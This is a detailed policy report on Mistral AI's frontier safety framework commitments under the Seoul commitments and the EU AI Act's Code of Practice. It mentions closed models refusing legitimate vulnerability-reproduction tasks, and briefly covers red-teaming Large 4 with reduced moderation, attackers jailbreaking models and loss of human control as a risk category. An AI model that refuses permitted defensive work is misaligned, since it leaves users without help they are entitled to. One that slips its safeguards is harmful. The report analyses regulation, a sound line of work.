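# Mistral AI's commitment to a safety and security framework under the EU Code of Practice

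## What did Mistral promise in Seoul and under the EU Code?

Mistral AI is a French AI developer whose models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Its largest model, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion parameters. Mistral trained it in its own European data centres and launched a preview on 6 October 2026, with the weights due by the end of that month.

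Mistral has twice promised to write down how it will handle the most serious risks from its AI models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, it and fifteen other companies each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, the general name for a company's published policy on severe risks. Such a policy states which dangers the company will test for, how much risk it would refuse to accept, and which safeguards it will apply. In July 2025, Mistral agreed to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Code's version of the document is called the safety and security framework. The two documents would cover much the same ground, but the first was promised to the public and the second mainly to a regulator.

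### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen companies, including Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu. More organisations joined before the next summit, and the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), included them by 7 February 2025.

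The companies promised to develop their frontier models responsibly and to show this by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Mistral had a little under nine months to do so.

Eight numbered paragraphs set out what the companies must do, and the framework has to show how. A company must assess the risks of its models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must then set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable. It has to explain how it arrived at them, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models come. It may define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. In each case, it should be possible to tell whether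 a model has crossed the threshold, so a statement of general principles would not be enough.

Under Paragraph IV, the strictest, each company must set out a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, and may develop or deploy the model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

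The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, to be open about how they carry it out, and to explain what part outsiders play in judging it. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but it should still share those details with trusted bodies such as its home government (for Mistral, the French government). This exception appears in the paragraph on openness about implementation. The opening paragraph, which contains the promise to publish a framework, has no such exception.

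Nobody is assigned to check whether the companies comply, and the text contains no penalty. The commitments also cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer some distance behind the leaders could argue that they don't apply to it. That argument looks weak for Mistral, which signed by name, with a deadline, and later described itself as "a frontier AI company" in a white paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*.

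### The Code's three chapters and who signed them

The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the World Internet Conference (2025), 13 independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. The Code has three chapters (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's category for models that can do many different tasks and go into many different products. A provider that follows these two chapters documents its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, and adopts a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including the signals rightsholders use to keep their work out of training data.

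The third chapter, on safety and security, contains the framework and concerns far fewer companies than the first two. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that it is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that a model falls into this group once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

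Mistral was the first leading AI company to agree to sign the Code, and OpenAI was the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI announced its intention to sign on 11 July 2025, one day after the Code was published. On 1 August, the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool and released a first list of signatories that included Mistral, according to MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). Mistral signed all three chapters of the Code.

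Two other companies that had made the Seoul commitments did not sign the full Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the law on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, a decision its executive Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July 2025, as Khayat (2026) recounts in *AI Act*. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Meta sees the Code as a brake on innovation and thinks that Europe has taken "the wrong path" with its AI policy.

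Meta still has to obey the AI Act, because the legal duties apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. A signatory accepts one particular method of meeting them, and in return the Commission offers less paperwork and more legal certainty, although adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. By signing the third chapter, Mistral therefore took on no substantive duties beyond those the Act would impose anyway once it had a model with systemic risk. The chapter requires little of Mistral until it has such a model.

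Some provisions matter especially to a developer that releases its models' weights. Models under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the transparency chapter's documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. The security commitment, which aims to prevent theft and leaks, does not apply to a model less capable than one that people can already download, and it ends for any other model when its developer makes the parameters public. The safety commitment has no such end point, so signatories must maintain appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's lifecycle.

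### Commitment 1, step by step

Under Commitment 1 of the safety and security chapter, signatories agree to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework to outline how they make sure that the systemic risks from their models are acceptable. Four measures follow the commitment. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the commitment's text on an unofficial website.

**Creating it (Measure 1.1).** The framework must describe, at a high level, everything the company does or plans to do to assess and reduce systemic risk. It must also contain:

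- the trigger points at which the company will run quick evaluations of a model, with reasons for choosing them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including a ladder of "systemic risk tiers";
- the safety and security measures that each tier would call for;
- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached, with the assumptions behind it;
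- whether, and how, governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model;
- who in the company is responsible for what;
- how the company will update the document.

The tiers correspond roughly to the Seoul thresholds, but the Code is more specific. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies must define measurable tiers, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and leave a safety margin in case their tests have missed something. The Code's forecast of when a model will reach the next tier has no counterpart in the Seoul text.

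The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles that a company must allocate and describe in its framework: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The Commission published the study in October 2026, more than a year after Mistral signed, because the measure on allocating responsibility needed clarifying.

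Under Measure 1.1, a company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model that meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. Neither deadline applies to a company without such a model.

Measure 1.2 requires the company to implement the framework it wrote. Throughout a model's life, it must run the quick evaluations at the trigger points, monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. At least once before release, it must also complete a full assessment: identify the systemic risks, analyse each of them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add mitigations and repeat the assessment. Under Commitment 4, signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have found the risks acceptable, which is close to what Mistral had already accepted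 in Seoul.

Measure 1.3 requires the company to review the framework every twelve months after the model reaches the market. It must do so sooner if there is reason to think the framework no longer works, such as a serious incident or a marked change in what a model can do. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and must include a record of any lapses and a plan to correct them. Each new version needs a number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

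Measure 1.4 requires the company to give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, access to the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it or any update. Measure 1.1 allows four weeks before that, so the AI Office should have the document about five weeks after a company declares a model with systemic risk.

### What a compliant document would contain

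METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) in the voice of an imaginary developer, with blanks for a real one to fill in. The November 2025 version has eight parts, covering risk assessment, mitigations, evaluation standards, monitoring, reports, responsibilities, transparency and updates. Under it, the developer always assesses four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale harmful manipulation.

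METR's August 2025 draft shows how specific a tier can be. One tier for cyber offence begins when a model can carry out damaging attacks by itself at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. METR proposes testing for this by checking whether the model can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the imaginary company must have security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber capabilities.

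That last safeguard would be hard for Mistral to copy. A company can check its customers while it runs the model on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights it can't control who uses them. An open-weight developer would need other safeguards for the same tier, or would have to withhold the weights. The Code allows this because it doesn't prescribe the tiers and mitigations, which are METR's own examples.

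The November draft also sets a timetable for testing. The developer would run quick evaluations each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training and before giving new teams access. It would normally repeat the full assessment of its most capable model on the market every six months.

METR warns that the draft may not comply fully with the Code, and does not consider it state-of-the-art or sufficient to bring risks down to an acceptable level. The Code's notion of state of the art "goes beyond best practice", so a company could not meet that standard simply by adopting what its competitors have already published.

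### Who gets to read it

Signatories could do all of this without publishing anything. Under Measure 10.2, they commit to publishing summarised versions of their framework and of their model reports (the separate risk reports they file for each model) only "as necessary". According to the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this means companies publish high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks. There is an exemption for models that count as "similarly safe or safer", which broadly means no riskier than a model that has already gone through the full assessment.

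A signatory can therefore comply with the Code by sharing its full framework only with the AI Office, but doing so would breach the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul commitments | The Code's safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that signed, for their frontier models | Signatories that provide a model with systemic risk |
| What triggers the duty | The signature itself, with publication due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and placing it on the market |
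| Who sees the document | The public | The AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody | The AI Office, using its powers under the AI Act since August 2026 |

The Code requires more than the Seoul text does and is backed by a regulator. But if a company has no model with systemic risk, only the Seoul text calls for a framework.

### Mistral's case against the AI Act's timetable

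In the month it agreed to sign the Code, Mistral also asked the EU to delay the rules that the Code supports. The World Internet Conference reported that more than 50 business leaders, including representatives of Mistral, Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the chip-machine maker ASML, signed a letter urging a delay. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* puts the number at 44 chief executives and says they asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to postpone the rules for general-purpose models by two years. The lower figure is probably an earlier count of the same letter. The Commission did not grant the delay, and the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025.

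Mistral explains its reasons most fully in the white paper. The paper is undated but cites Eurostat figures from December 2025, so it came out at least five months after the signing. Mistral argues that European digital laws overlap, that duplicate reporting burdens smaller firms most, and that the growing complexity could stifle investment and innovation in Europe. It wants common templates, a single place to report incidents, and relief for companies that have already met an equivalent duty under another law. It also wants new rules delayed until the standards and guidelines that explain them exist. On general-purpose models, it asks the EU to clarify the documentation requirements and to "define systemic-risk thresholds". Mistral says these changes should be made "without sacrificing underlying regulatory goals".

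The complaint about timing has merit. Providers saw the final Code 23 days before the rules took effect, and the Commission confirmed it as a compliance tool only one day before. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety and security chapter share Mistral's concern about thresholds. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they urged the Commission to give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and to explore thresholds that rest on more than computing power. However, they also called for a much larger AI Office, which Mistral's paper does not.

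Signing the Code was compatible with lobbying for delay, since the signature settled how Mistral would comply and the letter concerned when. The signature may even have undermined the letter. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the commitments by Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI could weaken further efforts to loosen the Act. Mistral's proposal in the white paper is harder to reconcile with the copyright chapter. It would have AI providers pay a levy on their revenue in exchange for protection from liability for training on material accessible on the web, replacing much of the legal regime that the chapter helps providers follow.

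On 9 November 2026 Mistral signed a third text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with nine other companies and the leaders of six countries. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists all the signatories. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork and commits developers, researchers and policymakers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports an objection from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak. The Paris Call has no deadlines, whereas the Seoul text set a date by which each company was to publish something.

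## When does the EU duty apply to Mistral's models?

The EU duty to write a safety and security framework begins when a provider has a model with systemic risk. Mistral labels its recent models as ordinary general-purpose models, and it has not published the figures outsiders would need to check that label.

### How a model comes under the duty

The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page showing the law as amended to 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", which regulators and providers judge with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

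A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations. Later rounds of training count toward the total. The Commission must adjust the threshold when better hardware or algorithms make it outdated, but it was still 10^25 after the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act.

*EU AI Act*, a client note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, cites Commission guidelines under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. That threshold is a hundredth of the training compute above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

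The provider must check whether its model meets the high-impact condition. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is over.

With its notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines advise it to supply benchmark results and details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the classification stands. Quinn Emanuel notes that contesting the classification does not suspend the duties, so a provider can't delay its framework by objecting.

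The Commission may also designate a model without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute and the number of registered users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

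These rules still apply to a model whose weights have been released. The open-source exemption from documentation duties ends once a model has systemic risk. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, so the exemption could cover the model only as long as it doesn't have systemic risk. Someone who downloads and modifies a model can also become a provider. Under the guidelines, this is likely when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original.

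### How Mistral classifies its models

Mistral's legal site has an entry for each family of models. In June 2026, the entry *Mistral Large 3.0* listed both versions of Large 3, released on 2 December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and did not mention systemic risk. *Mistral Medium 3.0* gives the same label to Medium 3.5, released on 29 April 2026. The only other label in these entries is "Specialized Model", which *Leanstral* applies to two narrower models.

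The labels are Mistral's own and do not bind the Commission. They also don't explicitly rule out systemic risk, because a model with systemic risk is by definition a general-purpose model too. But if Mistral had notified the Commission about Large 3, it would have had good reason to say so in an entry meant to give the model's legal classification, so the label probably reflects Mistral's view that the model is below the threshold for systemic risk.

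Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no entry for Large 2 or Large 4, though Mistral may have one. They also found no notification from Mistral and no Commission list naming one of its models. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets and confidentiality. Article 52 does not require anyone to publish the notifications, so Mistral could have sent one without the public knowing.

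### How much training would cross the line

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more in training to work out how to correct it. This count includes only the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token. Large 3 and Large 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network.

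Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). It would cross the 10^25 threshold at about 41 trillion training tokens (10^25 divided by 6 × 41 billion). For Large 4, Mistral gave 49 billion active parameters at the preview. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 52 billion when the weights came out on 29 October 2026. Large 4 would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens with the earlier figure, or about 32 trillion with the later one.

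Despite its name, Medium 3.5 may need far less data to cross the compute threshold. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles and therefore a weak source, puts the model at 128 billion parameters. It is unclear how many of these are active for each token, but if all of them are, the model would cross the threshold at about 13 trillion tokens. This estimate shows why a model's place in Mistral's range is a poor guide to its legal status.

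| Model | Release | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations | Mistral's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | 41 billion | About 41 trillion | General Purpose AI Model |
| Medium 3.5 | 29 April 2026 | 128 billion, if all are active | About 13 trillion | General Purpose AI Model |
| Large 4 | Preview 6 October 2026, weights 29 October | 52 billion | About 32 trillion | No entry found by 6 December 2026 |

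Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. Assuming each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 30 days, or about 60 at half that speed. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 older H200 GPUs, which would have taken about 96 days at an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each.

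After the preview, Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The computation used in this stage also counts towards the total. If the full cluster had run at the same assumed speed, those weeks would have added about 7 × 10^24 operations. The real figure is probably much lower, because the chips spend much of this stage generating answers, which uses them less efficiently.

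Mistral has not said how many tokens it used to train any of these models, how long the training took or how efficiently the chips ran. The calculations therefore show only what it would take for a model to exceed the threshold, not whether any model did. Large 4 plausibly exceeded it, since the hardware estimate implies that a month of training would be enough, and a month is not long for a company to spend training its largest model. The case for Large 3 is weaker, because its smaller cluster of older chips would have needed more than three months.

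Tech Jack Solutions, a website, cites April 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind AI models, and says 12 models had passed the 10^25 threshold. It lists Mistral among their developers but doesn't say which Mistral model passed or give a figure for it. Large 4 was not yet public, so if the report is right, it must refer to an earlier model such as Large 2 or Large 3. If the model was Large 2, which dates from 2024, passing the threshold would have no immediate consequence because of the Act's transition period.

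### Can a model qualify below the line?

On a narrow reading of the law, Mistral owes the EU no framework until one of its models passes 10^25 operations or the Commission designates one. This reading gives companies a clear rule and protects smaller developers from a burdensome duty that a regulator could otherwise impose by pointing to a good benchmark score.

The duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A model that achieved those capabilities with less computation is also covered. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A better training method could also produce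 a dangerous model with less computation, and a rule based only on compute would not cover it.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter agree, and say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, because the definition of systemic risk depends on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that view, a provider whose model exceeded 10^25 training operations could still have a good argument for an exemption if the model were well behind the most advanced ones.

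Large 4 is hard to classify under this test. Mistral describes it as competitive with the strongest open models in the world, a more modest claim than matching the best closed ones. In a blind comparison of coding quality that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, the preview came second of five models, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Mistral places it among the top five models, open or closed, in cybersecurity, and one dangerous ability may be enough to create a systemic risk.

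The capability test is also difficult to apply. Quinn Emanuel expects the Commission to specify the tools and benchmarks in further legislation. Until it does, a provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP cannot tell from a benchmark score when it must notify the Commission. The firm also warns that the Act raises compliance costs for models that pass the threshold but are much smaller than the best-known ones, making them less competitive.

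The narrow reading is therefore right that the duty doesn't apply to Mistral merely because it makes good models, but wrong to treat the training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations as the only trigger. If Large 4's training stayed below that threshold, Mistral would still have to consider whether the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk if it disagreed with Mistral's assessment.

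### When the duties begin

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* and Quinn Emanuel's note. Both predate the Digital Omnibus, so they would not reflect any later change to the 2027 deadline.

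The transition period covers Large 2 and Medium 3.0, which Mistral released in May 2025. It does not cover Large 3, Medium 3.5 or Large 4, so the full duties already apply to any of these that has systemic risk.

The Code requires a provider to have a confirmed framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. Under the guidelines, that happens when the provider first supplies the model in the EU by any means, including through an API. Mistral opened API access to Large 4 with the preview on 6 October 2026. If the model had already crossed the threshold by then, Mistral should have confirmed a framework by 22 September.

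Alternatively, the model may have crossed the threshold during the extra weeks of training before 29 October. Mistral would then have had to notify the Commission by 12 November at the latest, and under the Code it would have had four more weeks, until 10 December, to confirm its framework. In either case, the full framework would go to the AI Office, so the lack of a public version does not show that Mistral missed a deadline.

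### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order providers to take specific measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider just for failing to answer a formal request. Signing the Code gave Mistral some protection, because the Commission may treat commitments under it as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine.

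The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The European Commission explains that the Digital Omnibus also increased the AI Office's workload by giving it centralised oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after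 release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so confirming that Mistral received none would not settle its status. If Mistral did receive a request, whether it included the extra questions would show how the AI Office classifies its models.

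No enforcement action against Mistral was public by 6 December 2026. The Commission's known follow-up has concerned other companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. The newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. For Mistral, that would mean checking the token counts and training times that it has not published.

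## What has Mistral published about the safety of its models?

Mistral has published documentation for its models, rules for users, a pledge on child safety and a moderation tool. It does not appear to have published a frontier safety framework. Searches up to 6 December 2026, almost 22 months after the deadline Mistral accepted in Seoul, found neither a framework nor a summary of one.

### Checking for a framework

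METR, the non-profit that drafted the example framework, also keeps a list of the frameworks companies have published. In a copy saved on 6 December 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral among six Seoul signatories that had yet to publish one. The other five were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Twelve companies had published frameworks. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

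Mistral could probably have stayed off that list by publishing a fairly modest document. The twelve companies with frameworks included Cohere and Naver, neither of which competes with the largest American developers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), three of the twelve frameworks had no capability thresholds. Cohere's framework concentrated on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs rather than on catastrophes.

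The most recent outside check is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute compares the safety practices of nine AI companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It reports that Mistral had still not published its framework. This finding rests on public material because Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. METR has since changed its website, and a copy of its *Published company policies* from 19 November 2026 shows only versions of Anthropic's policy, so it doesn't show whether Mistral has published a framework.

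Mistral may still have sent the AI Office a confidential framework, as the Code allows.

### Documentation for each model

The fullest official record of a Mistral model is its entry on the company's legal site. The entry for Large 3 has a table of release dates, retirement dates and current status, and a zip archive of documentation that anyone can download. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not require this much openness, and it says that anyone who receives information from a provider's Model Documentation Form must respect its confidentiality.

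The entry does not describe the archive's contents, which could include test results that Mistral has not announced elsewhere. Even so, documentation of a finished model cannot replace a framework written in advance.

Mistral also publishes a model card, a short technical description that accompanies the weights. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* covers the model's design, suitable uses and the hardware needed to run it. The Future of Life Institute, which draws on model cards for this part of its index, found no mention of tests of Large 3 for biological, chemical or cyber risks. It also found no detailed behaviour specification, a document that explains how a developer wants its model to act and what the model should refuse to do.

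Mistral discloses little about its training data. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found no information about where Medium 3's training data came from, how much there was or how Mistral processed it. The report quotes a Mistral help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

That position is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, even for open-source models. The transition period covers Medium 3, but not Large 3 or Large 4. The entry for Large 3 has no separate link to a summary, though the archive may contain one. For Large 4, Mistral has disclosed that the training data covered more than 160 languages and that a significant share of it was multilingual, which is far less than a summary would need to include.

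### Rules for users and the child-safety pledge

Mistral's usage policy forbids people from using its products to create malware or exploit vulnerabilities, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*. It also forbids them from bypassing the products' safety filters. These rules matter less once people run a model themselves. Large 3's Apache 2.0 licence, for example, does not restrict how they use it.

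The most detailed safety promises concern child sexual abuse. In Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention*, an undated page, the company joins an initiative led by the child-protection group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. It promises to:

- remove abuse material from its training data and report confirmed cases to the authorities;
- stress-test models throughout development for their ability to produce such material;
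- fix any problems before hosting a model, then release it in phases and monitor for abuse;
- include a child-safety section in its model cards;
- publish reports on its progress.

This resembles a small framework for one kind of harm, because it links testing to safeguards and continues after release. However, it has no threshold at which Mistral would refuse to release a model, and several of the safeguards work only on Mistral's own platforms. The page also looks unfinished, because it has a bracketed placeholder where a reference to a Thorn resource should be.

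An outside test shows why published results would be useful. Davies (2025) reported in May that a US-based AI security company had tested two Mistral models that handle both images and text. The models gave detailed suggestions for persuading a minor to meet for sex, and information on making the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. Both models are older than Large 3, so the test does not show how Mistral's current models behave.

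### Shieldstral, a moderation model

In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that checks content for other AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA* explains how it works. A developer writes a rule as an ordinary question, such as whether a text incites physical violence, and can add instructions about the context or how strict to be. Shieldstral then reads the text or image, compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and outputs its decision as a single token. It can check a user's request before it reaches the main model, or the main model's answer before it reaches the user.

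Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, covers 12 languages and runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. It averages 84.9% on tests of text safety and 83.8% on tests that include images. Mistral reports that it matches or beats open moderation models up to seven times its size on several benchmarks.

Shieldstral is a practical safeguard for a business running a chatbot, which can adapt it to its own rules. But installing it is optional, and someone who downloads Large 4 to attack other people's systems can leave it out, so it does little about the severe risks that a safety and security framework is meant to address.

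### The tests and release of Large 4

Mistral says it was red-teaming Large 4, which means deliberately attacking the model to find dangerous behaviour, between its preview in October 2026 and the release of its weights 23 days later. The testers were cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities, who were to have access to the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

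Removing some of the restrictions was a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because a determined user can often train the refusals out of downloaded weights. Testing only the fully moderated version could underestimate what that user could do.

Large 4 changed during the testing. Stanciuc reports that extra reinforcement learning after the preview raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding through a command line, from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers repeated their work on the final version, some of their findings would apply to a weaker model than the one Mistral released.

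Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no published red-team result, risk assessment or list of testers. When it launched the preview, Mistral promised more details about the model's architecture, benchmarks and later training, but did not mention the red-team findings. Stanciuc describes feedback on usability from early testers identified only as governments and enterprises. They wanted more control over how long the model thinks, so Mistral added low and medium reasoning modes.

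When Mistral previewed Large 4, it reported that the model had solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from cybersecurity competitions. It also reported a score of 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patching it.

This was probably CyberGym-E2E, on which Stanciuc reports a score of 79% for the released version, level with MiMo-V2.6-Pro and three points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the two figures come from the same test, the score fell slightly during the extra training, although Mistral credits that training with making Large 4 the strongest open model for cyber defence. A gap of three points may also reflect chance or a change in how the test was run.

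The scores show that Large 4 is a capable security tool, but not how much it would help an attacker. Cybench is a poor guide to this because the best models already score close to the maximum. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on a 35-challenge version, and that Anthropic was looking for new measures because its latest models had saturated nearly all such tests. A risk assessment would also need to cover complete attacks on defended networks and compare what attackers achieve with and without the model.

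### Defenders' needs and irreversible release

Mistral argues that open weights help defenders because protecting software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, which closed models may refuse to do. Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the reproduce-and-patch test because they decline the task, while attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models, bypassing their restrictions. An organisation that runs Large 4 on its own machines can set its own policies and does not risk losing access during an incident.

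The near-zero scores support part of this argument, since they suggest that refusals block legitimate work as well as attacks. They also mean that Large 4 came first partly because it attempted the task, not only because it was more capable.

The main objection is that Mistral cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If someone discovers that Large 4 makes a serious attack much easier, Mistral can change only the version on its own servers. A company that releases weights therefore has more reason to finish its risk assessment before release than one that can withdraw its model later.

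As a compromise, Mistral could have continued its testing arrangement, offering the less restricted version to vetted defenders without giving the weights to everyone. Those defenders would then have depended on Mistral for access, which many of its customers want to avoid. Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends largely on how much Large 4 helps attackers, and the red-team findings are the most likely source of evidence on this.

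### Comparison with a full framework

The table compares Mistral's public material with the main elements of a framework. The last column shows how many of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 contained the closest equivalent to each element, by METR's count.

| Element | Mistral | What Mistral has published | Published frameworks with this element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Not found | No level of risk or capability at which it would stop a release | 9 of 12 |
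| Evaluations | Partial | Cyber scores for Large 4 and a promise of child-safety tests, but no schedule for testing severe risks | 9 of 12 |
| Safeguards | Partial | Usage policy, Shieldstral and child-safety measures, none tied to a model's level of risk | 12 of 12 |
| Security of weights | Not found | No policy for protecting weights before release | 11 of 12 |
| Responsibility | Not found | No account of who decides whether a model is safe enough | 12 of 12 |
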